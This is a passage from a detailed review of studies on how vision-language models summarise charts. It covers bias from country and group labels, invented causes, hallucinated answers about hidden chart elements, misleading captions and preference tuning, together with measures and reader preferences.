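Mahbub and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind on place names. They took 100 VisText charts, each about a single country, and removed the country's name from the image. Equal numbers of charts showed improvement, decline, little change and fluctuation. The researchers paired every chart with 60 countries, 20 from each of three income groups, and told the model in each request that the chart described the paired country. Six models responded to all 6,000 pairs, giving 36,000 responses that each contained a summary and an opinion.

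GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated how positive each response was, from 1 to 10, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.97. Three people rated a sample of 150 responses, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.967 with the models' ratings.

The researchers compared ratings of the same 100 charts for each of the 1,770 possible pairs of countries, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. They counted a pair as different if the p-value was below 0.05.

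| Model | Pairs of countries with different ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 28.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 26.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.6% |

If country names had no effect, about 5% of pairs would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, and even the lowest figure is well above that. In four of the models, ratings also differed significantly between high-income and low-income countries, and high-income countries tended to get more positive descriptions. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2-VL showed no significant difference between income groups.

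One chart shows unemployment falling overall with small ups and downs. When Gemini 1.5 Flash was told that the country was Australia, it stressed the fall and portrayed the government favourably, which comes close to claiming that the government caused the fall. When told that the country was South Sudan, it focused on the fluctuations and called them "alarming". Other responses about South Sudan described an "ongoing crisis" or "persistent economic instability", neither of which the charts could show.

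The country's name also influenced which true things the model reported. Both the fall and the fluctuations were visible in the chart, so a summary that mentioned only one could be fully supported and still be shaped by what the model associated with the country. A checker that checks each claim separately would miss this.

The researchers tried to reduce the differences by adding a sentence to the request saying that the country was "working very hard to improve" the relevant sector. The share of differing pairs fell from 44.5% to 24.2% for GPT-4o-mini, but rose from 28.5% to 37.2% for Claude 3 Haiku and from 14.6% to 20.6% for Qwen2-VL. The added sentence acts as another label and makes a claim that the chart doesn't support. The resulting summaries of poor countries were more cheerful but no better grounded in the data.

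The study measured tone and didn't count causes. If a model invented the same cause for Australia and South Sudan in an equally cheerful tone, the ratings could not differ. The study also asked for an opinion, which invites interpretation that a plain request for a summary might not. The results are good evidence that a country's name can change how a model interprets identical data, but they don't show how often it changes the cause the model gives.

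### Changing the social group

Rahman, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the approach from countries to social groups in *Same Chart, Different Story*. Their test collection, ChartBias, has 820 real charts that name no group on the attribute being tested. For each chart, they swapped one word pair in the request, such as White and Black, high-income and low-income, or citizen and immigrant. They tested 12 models on six attributes (race, income, age, religion, gender and immigration status) and collected 155,484 responses.

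The main measure, narrative shift, is how far the interpretation moves when only the group changes. After hiding the group names, the researchers converted each response into a vector with a small language model. If u and w are the vectors for the two groups, the distance between the responses is

d = 1 − (u · w) / (|u| |w|),

which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction. The researchers treated distances above 0.10 as meaningful, after reading 200 pairs and finding that those above this value typically differed in substance or tone.

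For race, the average distance was 0.15 for GPT-4o, with 74% of pairs above the threshold, and 0.21 for the newer GPT-5, with 90% above it. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged only 0.02 for race and 0.03 for income, but 0.25 for religion, the highest of any model on that attribute. A model's stability can depend on which label is swapped, so a tester can't clear it by trying only one. In one example, GPT-4o described the same fall in youth unemployment as "substantial improvement" when the line was labeled as White youth and as a "lack of meaningful progress" when it was labeled as Black youth.

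These figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary summaries, for two reasons. First, the request told models to give a strong opinion and a "polarized perspective" in exactly five sentences. Second, the threshold came from reading pairs of answers, not from measuring how much two answers to an identical request differ. The repeated batch in the invented test provides that comparison. Some of the distance must be ordinary variation in wording, though Claude's very low figures for race suggest that this variation can be small, at least for that model.

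Rahman and colleagues also measured group hallucination, in which a model assigns a chart to a group without evidence. The model first wrote a factual analysis of the chart, then used it to decide which of two groups the chart more likely represented. No chart favoured either group, so the right response was to decline, but most models almost never did. The researchers say that declining was allowed, but the prompt they print lists only two options, A and B, and gives "A" as an example answer. A model that follows it has to pick one. The choice may also rest on reasonable guesswork, since most countries have more citizens than immigrants, and GPT-5 picked "citizen" 80% of the time.

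More tellingly, some models' choice of group depended on whether the trend was good or bad. The table gives the percentage of charts that each of four models assigned to the White group and to the low-income group.

| Model | White, good trend | White, bad trend | Low-income, good trend | Low-income, bad trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 50.3 | 58.7 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5 | 63.0 | 58.6 | 56.3 | 87.7 |
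| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.7 | 58.2 | 77.4 | 40.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 49.4 |

The lack of an option to decline can't explain these gaps, because the options were the same for good and bad trends. The models all tended to guess, but their guesses followed different patterns. GPT-4o and GPT-5 connected bad trends with low incomes, as the stereotype would predict. Gemini 3 Flash did the reverse, and Claude 4 Sonnet showed little difference.

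The experiment reverses the label-swap test by going from the line to a label. GPT-4o and GPT-5 had learned associations strong enough to work in that direction too, so it is less surprising that a label can lead a model to supply a cause.

Rahman and colleagues reduced narrative shift by replacing the group's name with a neutral placeholder while the model extracted facts from the chart. The system then wrote both versions from those facts and rewrote them if they differed too much. For race, the share of pairs above the threshold fell from 74% to 17% for GPT-4o and from 85% to 3% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's share was 23% without the placeholder and 33% without the rewriting step, so both contributed.

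This success is partly due to the rewriting instructions, which told the model to minimise differences in wording. Two versions can also agree on the same invented cause. The instructions forbade unsupported causal claims, but the distance measure can't show whether the model followed this instruction. Hiding the label is still a promising way to reduce such claims. A model that read the invented chart under the title "[TOPIC] per 100,000" could report the fall from 12.0 to 3.0 and would be unlikely to mention vaccination. A later step could restore the title before the model wrote the final summary, but the model might then give vaccination as the cause.

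### Keeping the labels and changing the data

The opposite experiment keeps the labels and changes the data. In *CHARTOGRAPHER*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 321 published charts as computer code and used the code to draw ten new versions of each, with different data but the same subject and layout. They gave 15 models 440 sets, each pairing one question with an original chart and its ten variants. A program recalculated the correct answer for each variant.

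The analysis covered cases where a model had answered correctly on the original chart, and sorted its answers on the variants into correct answers, stale predictions and noisy updates. A stale prediction repeats the original answer when it is no longer right, and a noisy update is a new answer that is wrong. On ChartMuseum, the hardest of the three collections, commercial models were right on 57.9% of variants, gave noisy updates on 32.7% and stale predictions on 9.4%. Open models were right on 41.0%, with 43.2% noisy updates and 15.8% stale predictions. On ChartQA, which has more conventional charts, stale predictions were only 0.5% for commercial models and 2.3% for open ones.

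Each request contained a single chart, so a model couldn't copy an answer from earlier in the conversation. One chart showed the ages at which people take up various activities, and the question asked which "time waster" lasted longest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered "Watching TV" for the original chart. It gave the same answer for a variant where this was wrong, with reasons that fitted the original better than the variant.

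To see how common this was, the researchers had another model score, from 0 to 100, how much the reasoning on a variant reused specific claims from the reasoning on the original. For GPT-5.4, the average was 89.1 for stale predictions and 59.2 for noisy updates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed similar gaps. Some gap is inevitable, because reasoning that leads to the same answer tends to make the same claims. Jiang and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with the models having memorised the charts but doesn't prove that they did, since visual mistakes, difficult variants and random variation could also produce it.

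For most models and charts, wrong answers came more often from failed attempts to read the new data than from repeating the old answer. A model would probably detect a change in the direction of a simple line. Suppose the invented chart keeps the title "COVID-19 deaths per 100,000, January to May 2021" but its values now rise from 3.0 to 12.0 instead of falling. If a summary still reported a fall thanks to vaccination, the chart would contradict it. A more likely summary says that deaths rose because of a new variant. That summary describes the line correctly, but the chart supports a new variant no better than it supported vaccination. Passing this test therefore shows that a model is reading the data, but not whether the causes it gives come from the data.

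### When a label is missing or a caption is false

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) tested what eight models do when part of a figure is unreadable or its caption is wrong. The researchers collected 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts from scientific papers. To make part of a figure unreadable, they blurred single elements, such as one category name, and left the rest clear.

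Some blurred elements were impossible to work out from the rest of the figure. When asked about them directly, GPT-5.2 acknowledged the problem 8% of the time and made up an answer 96% of the time, so a few answers must have done both. In one figure, the hidden label was "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the chart. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the problem 71% of the time, and no other model exceeded 19%. Describing clear figures well evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will acknowledge what it can't see, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost equal quality scores on clear figures, at 91.6 and 90.2 out of 100.

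The other blurred elements could be inferred, like a missing number on a regular axis, where a hidden tick between 20 and 40 must be 30. When models supplied an answer for these elements, they were right between 14% and 66% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 14% for the elements that couldn't be inferred. Filling a gap from context can therefore work when the context narrows the possibilities enough. The cause of a falling death rate is more like the hidden category name, because the chart leaves many possibilities open. A model's guess at a cause may still be right more often than its guess at a category name, because it has a lot of information about famous epidemics and none about one paper's category names.

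The researchers created each misleading caption by inserting two or three false claims about the figure, then measured the share of those claims on which a model's description followed the image instead of the caption. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.89 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.74. Phi-4 Multimodal scored only 0.05 because it repeated nearly all the false claims.

A model could check those false claims by looking. It could not check a caption saying that vaccination caused the fall on the invented chart that way, so the 0.89 may overstate how well the best models would resist an unsupported cause. A faithful summary could still report the claim by attributing it to the caption, as in "The caption credits vaccination."

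### When outside knowledge becomes a fault

Reading any chart takes some outside knowledge, such as what "per 100,000" means and that people want death rates to fall. Knowing the likely causes can also help the reader. COVID-19 vaccines did prevent many deaths, and a reader who knew nothing about early 2021 might learn more from a mention of them than from another value read off the axis. A rule against all outside knowledge would remove this benefit.

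A summary can mislead by presenting an explanation from the model's background knowledge as something the chart shows. For example, "The rate fell from 12.0 to 3.0 as vaccination took effect" combines an observation with an explanation, and a reader who can't see the chart can't tell which part came from it. Even if the explanation is true, the reader may wrongly cite the chart as evidence for it. A second model asked to check the sentence may accept it based on the same background knowledge.

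Turning general knowledge into a claim about a particular case is also a mistake. Trials can establish that a vaccine prevents deaths, but not how much of the fall in deaths in one region over twenty weeks was due to vaccination. Vaccination is a plausible cause of that fall, but the summary in the invented example presents it as the actual cause.

A better version for the chart dated 2021 would be: "Many countries were vaccinating against COVID-19 during these weeks. The chart does not show whether this contributed to the fall." The first sentence still comes from outside the chart, so it is unsupported in the sense used here, but it is separate from the description and a reader can look it up. It would be false for the chart dated 2020 and irrelevant to the one about complaints, so the model has to check its knowledge against the labels before using it. The original invented chart has no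 disease, date or place in its labels to check against, so any mention of vaccination there would be a guess about both the chart's subject and the cause of the fall.

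## Requests and quality measures that ask for an explanation

Whether a model mentions a likely cause for a trend from its background knowledge depends partly on the request, which is q in the formula for the probability of a summary. Changing "Describe this chart" to "Explain what this chart means" changes the probability of every word that follows.

For the invented chart, a complete answer to "Describe this chart" can stop after reporting the fall in the death rate from 12.0 to 3.0. "What insights does this chart offer?" is harder to answer from five points on one line, because a model that has already described the trend has little left to add except causes and consequences. "Why did the death rate fall?" implies that the model can give a cause, but a faithful reply would have to say that the chart doesn't show one.

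A user who asks why something happened should expect the summary to give a cause, but the person who reads a summary often didn't write the request. In an app that describes charts to blind people, for example, the reader may never see the developer's prompt, which may ask for "significance".

### An experiment in which models labelled their own claims

Eliza and Rahman's study of July 2026, *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, shows what models write when a prompt openly asks for outside knowledge. The researchers gave 102 charts to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Forty-two charts came from Our World in Data, 30 from VisText, 20 from research papers on human-computer interaction, and 10 from a gallery of charts built for screen readers. Each model described every chart under four conditions, which produced 102 × 3 × 4 = 1,224 descriptions:

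1. The model received the image with its accompanying information, which could include a data table, captions, alt text or an expert's commentary, depending on the source.
2. It received the same information without the image.
3. It received only the image.
4. It received only the image, and the prompt announced that accompanying information existed but that the researchers had withheld it.

In the prompt, the models were told that they were helping blind and low-vision users and asked for insights "based on your knowledge and the provided metadata". They had to write under four headings (Contextual Insights, Domain-Specific Explanations, Real-World Significance, and Other) and label each claim DIRECT, DERIVED or SPECULATIVE. For each SPECULATIVE claim, they also had to name the field of knowledge it came from.

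In a program's count of 17,755 labels, 73.9% of the claims under Real-World Significance were SPECULATIVE, compared with 13.8% under Contextual Insights. The Real-World Significance figure ranged from 58.2% to 86.4% across the combinations of model and condition, so it was high even when the models had all the accompanying information.

The instructions for the two headings explain much of this gap. Under Contextual Insights, the prompt required the model to state what the chart was, who had produced it and why, and a title and source line often supply most of that information. Under Real-World Significance, the model had to explain why the data mattered, whom they affected, which decisions depended on them and what would happen if the trend continued. Few charts include any of this. The prompt also required every claim under this heading to be "grounded in provided domain story and stakeholder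 context", but a model given only the image had no such story. It could either leave the section almost empty or use its own knowledge.

The models were asked for outside knowledge, so the 73.9% doesn't measure how often they add it unprompted. Eliza and Rahman didn't include a plain request for a description for comparison. Many of the SPECULATIVE claims also weren't about causes. Some were only statements that policymakers could use the data to set priorities.

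### How far the labels can be trusted

The models assigned the labels themselves, and nobody checked the labels independently. The outputs for one chart in the study's supplement show why independent checks matter. The chart gives the death rates of women and girls at six ages from 1933 to 2023, for the world, India, Japan and the United States.

Given only the image, Gemini wrote that the long decline was "driven by improvements in clean water, sanitation, antibiotics, vaccines, and maternal care". This is a real case of a model attributing a falling death rate to vaccines, and it is closer to the invented example than the summary that attributed Adidas's profits to the pandemic. Gemini labelled the claim SPECULATIVE, which was correct because the chart shows no causes.

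The next sentence attributed Japan's fall to "its rapid economic development and universal healthcare system". Gemini labelled this sentence DERIVED, citing a comparison of Japan's line with the others. That comparison supports the claim that Japan's rates fell to among the lowest, but it provides no evidence about the economy or healthcare. The label covered both the trend and its explanation because they were in the same sentence.

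For the same image, GPT-5.4 wrote more cautiously that recent spikes in deaths are often associated with pandemics, severe heat, conflict or reporting disruptions, but that the cause couldn't be identified from the chart alone. It labelled this SPECULATIVE too. The label therefore covers both Gemini's unqualified assertion and GPT-5.4's list of possibilities, although only Gemini's assertion would mislead a reader about what is known.

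A reader who trusted everything labelled DERIVED in these examples would have accepted an unsupported causal claim, but there are too few examples to estimate an error rate.

### What more data and a warning changed

The table shows, in percentage points, how the mix of labels changed in two comparisons. An asterisk marks changes whose direction is uncertain because the 95% interval that Eliza and Rahman calculated by resampling the charts includes zero.

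| Change | Model | DIRECT | DERIVED | SPECULATIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accompanying information added to the image | Gemini | +10.4 | −8.0 | −2.4* |
| | GPT | +6.9 | −0.7* | −6.2 |
| | Llama | +1.4* | −0.1* | −1.3* |
| Withheld information announced | Gemini | +5.5 | −6.6 | +1.1* |
| | GPT | +3.5 | −3.2 | −0.4* |
| | Llama | −4.5 | +1.8* | +2.7* |

With the accompanying information, Gemini and GPT made more claims that they could label DIRECT, and GPT and Llama gave more accurate numbers. The share of claims labeled SPECULATIVE clearly fell only for GPT. GPT may not have named fewer causes, though, because this share would also fall if it kept all its explanations and added several values from a table.

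The information supplied with a chart can contain an explanation. One VisText chart shows that 63% of survey respondents were concerned about finding a job. Its caption mentioned Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a theory that people attend to basic needs before others, even though Tang and colleagues had told caption writers to leave out background knowledge. Gemini repeated the theory and labelled it DIRECT because the caption contained it. GPT-5.4, given the same caption, wrote that the information about the survey didn't support the theory. A DIRECT claim can therefore be faithful to the model's input and still go beyond the chart.

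Telling the models that information had been withheld didn't clearly change any model's SPECULATIVE share or consistently increase hedging, refusals to answer or requests for the missing information. The models did give higher scores to the evidence they had, even though the image was the same. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini's average rose from 1.16 to 1.73, GPT's from 1.83 to 2.86 and Llama's from 1.63 to 2.21.

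The wording of the prompts may explain this. The ordinary prompt listed each kind of accompanying information and marked the missing ones "[NOT PROVIDED]", while the other replaced the list with a short announcement. A list of gaps might well lead a model to score its evidence lower. Because the prompts differed in several ways, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the announcement. Both prompts still asked for real-world significance, so a model that responded to the announcement by leaving out explanations would have failed part of its task.

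### Questions about information a chart lacks

*CHARTHAL* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond when a user asks directly for something that isn't in a chart. It put 1,062 questions about charts from scientific papers to 15 models. An AI model drafted the questions and answers, and people checked and corrected them. Of the questions, 344 asked for missing information, 269 were about an unrelated topic, 210 started from a false premise and 239 were answerable. Each group included factual questions, questions that needed reasoning, and open-ended ones.

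For the invented chart, "What was the death rate at week 25?" would be a factual question about missing information. "The rate rose over the twenty weeks. What was it at week 20?" has a false premise. "Why did the rate fall?" is an open-ended question about missing information.

GPT-4o marked each answer as pass or fail. An answer to a factual question about missing information passed only if it said the information was absent. An answer to an open-ended question could also pass if it speculated in clearly uncertain terms. For example, "The chart does not show why, but vaccination may have contributed" would pass, and "Vaccination caused the fall" would fail.

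The table gives the percentage of answers that passed for six of the models.

| Model | Missing information | False premise | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.8 | 19.0 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6 | 49.5 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.9 | 6.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5 | 30.8 | 16.7 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 9.0 | 79.9 |
| o4-mini | 12.2 | 1.9 | 67.4 |

Doing well on answerable questions didn't mean a model could recognise missing information. GPT-5-mini had the best score of any model on answerable questions but failed 84% of those about missing information, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B did better on missing information than on answerable questions. Setting GPT-5 to reason for longer didn't raise its score on missing information, which went from 30.8% to 29.1%. Wang, Cui and colleagues suggest that training biases models toward producing an answer instead of judging whether one is possible.

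The researchers deliberately gave the models no instruction about unanswerable questions. They measured the effect of such an instruction on the unanswerable questions from CharXiv, the source of their charts. When the prompt included instructions for handling unanswerable questions, the score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 1.4% to 76.0%, and that of the 7B version from 18.0% to 56.6%. The wording of a request can evidently determine whether a small model admits that information is missing. Because the test contained only unanswerable questions, it can't show whether the models also began refusing questions they could have answered.

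These results show that many models will give an answer when asked for information a chart lacks. The missing information also included things like absent years and categories, and the results don't score causes separately. They also don't show how often a model would include a cause in a summary unprompted, since the questions asked for the missing information directly. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

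### Whether a good summary explains

Adding a cause is a fault only if a summary isn't supposed to explain the data, and researchers who build chart datasets disagree about whether it should.

VisText leaves out explanations, as well as judgements that rely on background knowledge. Tang and colleagues' instructions to caption writers gave the example of a chart of cars' horsepower and fuel economy. Writers could say that European and Japanese cars seemed to have better fuel economy, but not that the United States did a poor job of making environmentally efficient cars, which the instructions treated as background knowledge. A claim about why American cars used more fuel would go even further beyond the chart.

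In *ChartFI*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view, that a high-quality description should use knowledge of the field to explain the causes and implications of what a chart shows. Their benchmark has 896 charts from research papers, each with a reference description. GPT-5.2 drafted the descriptions from the images, and Gemini 3 Pro added explanations based on the papers' text. Three of the researchers checked the claims against both the chart and the paper and removed those they couldn't verify.

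An explanation found only in the paper could pass this check. The models under test receive only the chart, so they lack the source of the explanation, like a model trained on a journalist's caption without the article. They can match such an explanation only by inferring it from what they learned in training.

One of the benchmark's measures, Acuity, is meant to capture whether a description gets from what a chart shows to what it means. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores each description from 1 to 5 on up to five points: accurate and relevant use of knowledge about the field, efficient use of that knowledge, choice of the most important findings, explanation of causes, and synthesis across several variables. If Aᵢ is the score on point i and N is the number of points that apply,

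Acuity = (1/N) Σ Aᵢ.

The score for explaining causes, called Etiological Explanation, has two criteria. The explanation should be plausible and based on knowledge of the field, and the description should clearly separate speculation from interpretations that the evidence supports.

The invented chart has only one variable, so the point about synthesis wouldn't apply and N would be 4. Suppose a summary scored 3 on three points and 1 on causes because it named none. Its Acuity would be (3 + 3 + 3 + 1)/4 = 2.5. If it added that vaccination was one possible cause but that the chart couldn't confirm this, and its score on causes rose to 4, its Acuity would be 3.25. The score for "Vaccination caused the fall" is less clear, because that claim meets the first criterion and fails the second. Since one score covers both criteria, the judge has to decide how much an unmarked guess should lower it.

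Another measure, Informativeness, favours explanations. It gives base weights of 1, 6, 7 and 7 to statements at Levels 1 to 4, then adjusts them for the mix of levels in the reference description. Before that adjustment, a statement about a cause counts as much as one about a trend and seven times as much as one about an axis. The benchmark scores faithfulness separately, so a developer who checked all the measures could see a conflict between them.

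All seven models tested scored lowest on explaining causes, one of the five Acuity points. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 2.54, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 2.47 and GPT-5.4 with 2.44, and InternVL3.5-14B came last with 1.32. Wang, Shao and colleagues conclude that models rarely explain what their observations imply. But a model could also score low by giving explanations without marking speculation, and the averages don't distinguish missing explanations from unmarked ones.

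If their reading is right, the request probably explains much of the difference. Their request was for "a description of the chart(s)" in at least 150 words and didn't mention causes or significance, whereas Eliza and Rahman asked for context and significance and got a great deal of outside knowledge. The charts also differed. A heatmap from a computer science paper is much less likely to match a famous story than a line chart of death rates.

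The scores on causes broadly agree with human judgments made using the same criteria. On 80 descriptions, the rank correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores and those of human experts was 0.79. The experts had studied the scoring rules beforehand, so this agreement shows that the model applies the rules much as people do, but not that readers want causes in a summary.

### What blind and sighted readers prefer

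Lundgard and Satyanarayan asked 30 blind and 90 sighted people to rank chart descriptions by how useful they would be. Each of the 15 charts had four descriptions written by people, one for each level, and participants did not see which level each one represented. Blind participants ranked the descriptions for all 15 charts and sighted participants for five, so each chart received 30 rankings from each group.

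Sighted readers found Levels 3 and 4 the most useful. Blind readers preferred Levels 2 and 3, and ranked Levels 1 and 4 as the least useful. The rankings did not differ significantly by chart type, topic or difficulty.

In written comments, 19 of the 30 blind readers (63%) were emphatic that descriptions should leave out subjective interpretation, context and editorialising. One wanted "straight facts, not presumptions or guesstimates", and another wanted time to interpret the numbers before reading someone else's analysis. Among sighted readers, 37 of 90 (41%) wanted such content included, often because they valued descriptions that told a story or drew a conclusion. Only four sighted readers (4%) said that a description should exclude Level 4 content.

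The blind readers may have this preference because they often have only the text, so they can't look at the chart, as sighted readers can, to see where description ends and interpretation begins. Lack of familiarity with data is an unlikely reason, since the blind readers rated their understanding of statistical concepts at 5.9 out of 7 on average, slightly above the sighted readers' 5.67.

The study has limits as a guide to AI summaries. Each description contained only one level, and 40% of the blind readers said the most useful descriptions would combine several. The blind participants came from the researchers' friends in the blind community and a call on Twitter, and most of the sighted ones were under 30. The study also did not test a description that gave the data first and then a clearly marked explanation. Some of the blind readers who objected to guesses mixed with facts might accept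 that.

Wang, Shao and colleagues cite this study, along with VisText, for the claim that both sighted and visually impaired readers prefer descriptions with context, but the study's blind readers ranked contextual descriptions among the least useful. A benchmark that rewards explanations is closer to what the sighted readers wanted, though blind people most need charts put into words.

### Whether preference tuning rewards confident explanations

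Readers' preferences can also influence a model through training. In preference tuning, people or other models compare answers, and training then makes the preferred kind more probable. One common method first trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score. *Painting with Words*, a 2025 paper on captions for general images, gives the usual loss:

L = −E[ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))].

Here, *Painting with Words* (2025) uses x for the input, y⁺ for the preferred answer, y⁻ for the rejected one and r for the score. E is the average over all comparisons, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in scores into a probability.

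Suppose raters compare two summaries of the invented chart. Summary A only describes the fall, while summary B adds that vaccination caused it. If 70% of raters prefer B, the loss is lowest when σ(r_B − r_A) = 0.70, so B scores ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85 higher than A. Reinforcement learning then makes summaries like B more likely. The calculation uses only the raters' choices, so the result is the same whether they liked the explanation, the confident tone or the extra length.

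Whether raters would choose B is uncertain. The sighted readers in Lundgard and Satyanarayan's study might, but the blind readers probably would not. The readers ranked levels of content, and the study did not vary how confidently a description stated a cause. Preferences also differ between groups of sighted people. In *GPT-4 as an Effective Zero-Shot Evaluator for Scientific Figure Captions* (2023), undergraduates prioritized captions that stated a figure's main message, while another group of students cared most about references to the terms and text in the figure. A main message can be a trend rather than a cause, so this is only weak evidence of a preference for causal claims.

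The instructions to raters also affect which summary they prefer. B has an advantage if developers ask for the more helpful or complete summary. Raters asked which summary stays within the evidence should prefer A, if they notice that the cause is missing from the chart.

Researchers have trained figure-captioning models on human feedback. *Enhancing Scientific Figure Captioning Through Cross-modal Learning* (2024) describes one framework for this, FigCaps-HF. But no published study seems to have measured whether preference tuning makes a model name more causes in chart summaries, or state them more confidently.

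In the closest test, Wang, Cui and colleagues evaluated a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B that its developers had preference-tuned to reduce hallucination. It scored 4.05% overall on ChartHal, compared with 4.14% for the original model, a difference of about one answer out of 1,062. On questions about missing information, it scored 2.62%, compared with 2.91% for the original. The researchers suggest that the method needs suitable training examples from the same domain, which are scarce. The original model failed almost every question, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models. The researchers also didn't test whether ordinary preference tuning encourages invented content.

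Preference tuning can also target how a model reads charts. *Learning More from Less* (2026) pairs a chart with a slightly altered version and trains the model to prefer the answer that is correct for the original over the one that is correct for the altered chart. If the last value in the invented chart were changed from 3.0 to 6.0, the model would learn to prefer "3.0" over "6.0" for the original. This should make the model attend to the data, but it doesn't train it to avoid naming vaccination as a cause, because neither answer mentions a cause.

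Rewarding different qualities separately is a more promising approach for causal claims. *Painting with Words* describes one reward for avoiding hallucination and another for richness of detail. In a chart summary, adding an unsupported cause could raise the richness reward and lower the hallucination reward. The effect on the model would depend on how developers weighted the two rewards, and on whether the hallucination reward treated a plausible but unsupported cause as an error.

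Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the same charts and the same plain request before and after preference tuning, then counting how many causes appear in each version's summaries and how many of those are stated as fact.

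## Wording that is stronger than the evidence

Naming a cause that the chart doesn't show and stating a claim more firmly than the evidence allows are separate faults. "Vaccination may have contributed to the fall" has only the first. "The rate at week 20 was 3.02", read by eye from an axis, has only the second. Claim (d) in the invented summary, "Vaccination caused the fall", has both. Softer wording can correct only the second fault. Counting the causes that a model names would measure the first fault, and counting how many of them it states as fact would measure the second.

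### From "fell while" to "drove"

The table rewrites claim (d) at four strengths.

| Wording | What the writer is committed to |
|---|---|
| "The rate fell while vaccination was under way." | The fall and the vaccinations happened in the same weeks. |
| "The rate fell after the vaccine rollout." | The rollout came first. |
| "Vaccination may have contributed to the fall." | An effect is possible. |
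| "Vaccination drove the fall." | Without vaccination, most of the fall would not have happened. |

Even the mildest version goes beyond the invented chart, which has no calendar dates and nothing about vaccination. If the chart also showed the start of the rollout and the weekly number of doses, it could support the first two sentences, but not the last.

The phrase "fell after the rollout" literally gives only the order of two events. But many things happened before the fall, so a reader will assume that the writer mentioned the rollout because it mattered. The phrase therefore implies a cause without stating one, and a checker that compared only the dates would pass it. "While" suggests a causal link too, but more weakly. A writer who wants to report only the timing can add that the chart doesn't show whether the two events are connected.

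"Drove" implies a larger effect than "contributed". The invented rate fell by 9.0, from 12.0 to 3.0. Suppose a good study estimated that it would have fallen to 4.0 without vaccination. Vaccination would then account for only 1.0 of the 9.0, so "contributed" would be right and "drove" would be wrong. If the estimate had been 10.0 instead, vaccination would account for 7.0 and "drove" would be fair, but the chart would look the same.

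### Why a hedge is not support

"May have contributed" can mean that nothing rules out an effect, or that there is some reason to suspect one. The first meaning is true of vaccination in the invented chart, but also of many other causes. A reader who sees only vaccination mentioned will probably take the second meaning, and the chart gives no reason to suspect vaccination in particular. The hedged claim is less misleading than "drove", but it is still unsupported.

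Researchers disagree about how to score such claims. ChartHal accepted open-ended answers that speculated in clearly uncertain terms. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter view, arguing that even "may suggest stress" can go too far if the data hold no evidence of stress. The stricter standard suits readers who only want to know what the chart shows, but someone who has asked for possible causes may find a clearly marked guess useful.

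### An audit of 14,922 explanations

Zhu and colleagues studied what they call epistemic overreach, in which an explanation implies more than the evidence justifies. They picked 829 cases from sensor records and self-reports in three studies of American college students. In each case, a student's activity, sleep or mood had dropped well below that student's usual level. Three language models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano) explained each case under every combination of three amounts of evidence and two prompts, producing 14,922 explanations.

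The researchers scored these explanations with 16 yes-or-no questions in five groups. An explanation's score is the share of the 16 questions answered yes, so 0 means no overreach. For each group of questions, the table shows the average share of yes answers under the less restrictive prompt, as a range across the three datasets.

| Kind of overreach | Questions | What they look for | Average score |
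|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 3 | Causes or mechanisms the evidence doesn't support | 0.295–0.394 |
| Confidence | 3 | Speculation stated as established, or too little hedging | 0.232–0.263 |
| Diagnostic inference | 3 | Unsupported claims about illness or state of mind | 0.167–0.220 |
| Missing context | 3 | Gaps in the data ignored or filled by assumption | 0.017–0.035 |
| Temporal inference | 4 | Events in the wrong order or at the wrong time | About 0 |

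The models usually described the unusual day correctly and kept events in order, but then added a cause. One student's mood score fell to 1.0, after 3.0 and 2.0 on the previous two days. GPT-5-nano reported the drop accurately but added causes that the record didn't support, and its explanation was marked down on 7 of the 16 questions, a score of 0.438.

Scores were much lower on average, between 0.139 and 0.168 under the less restrictive prompt, or a yes on a little over two of the 16 questions. A summary with a low score can still make a serious unsupported claim. "Vaccination drove the fall" might get a yes for an unsupported cause, for overstated certainty and for insufficient hedging, for a score of 3/16, or about 0.19. Changing "drove" to "may have contributed" could remove the last two and lower the score to about 0.06, but the cause would still be unsupported.

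Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the scoring, with instructions to use only the evidence in each case. Two of the researchers also independently scored 100 explanations. For 75% of these, they agreed on whether there was any overreach, and they agreed on 86.3% of the individual questions. Their overall scores differed by 0.091 on average, which is large compared with typical scores of about 0.15. These results show how consistently people can apply the questions, but Zhu and colleagues report no comparison between the people's answers and Claude's, so they could have missed a consistent bias in the automated scores.

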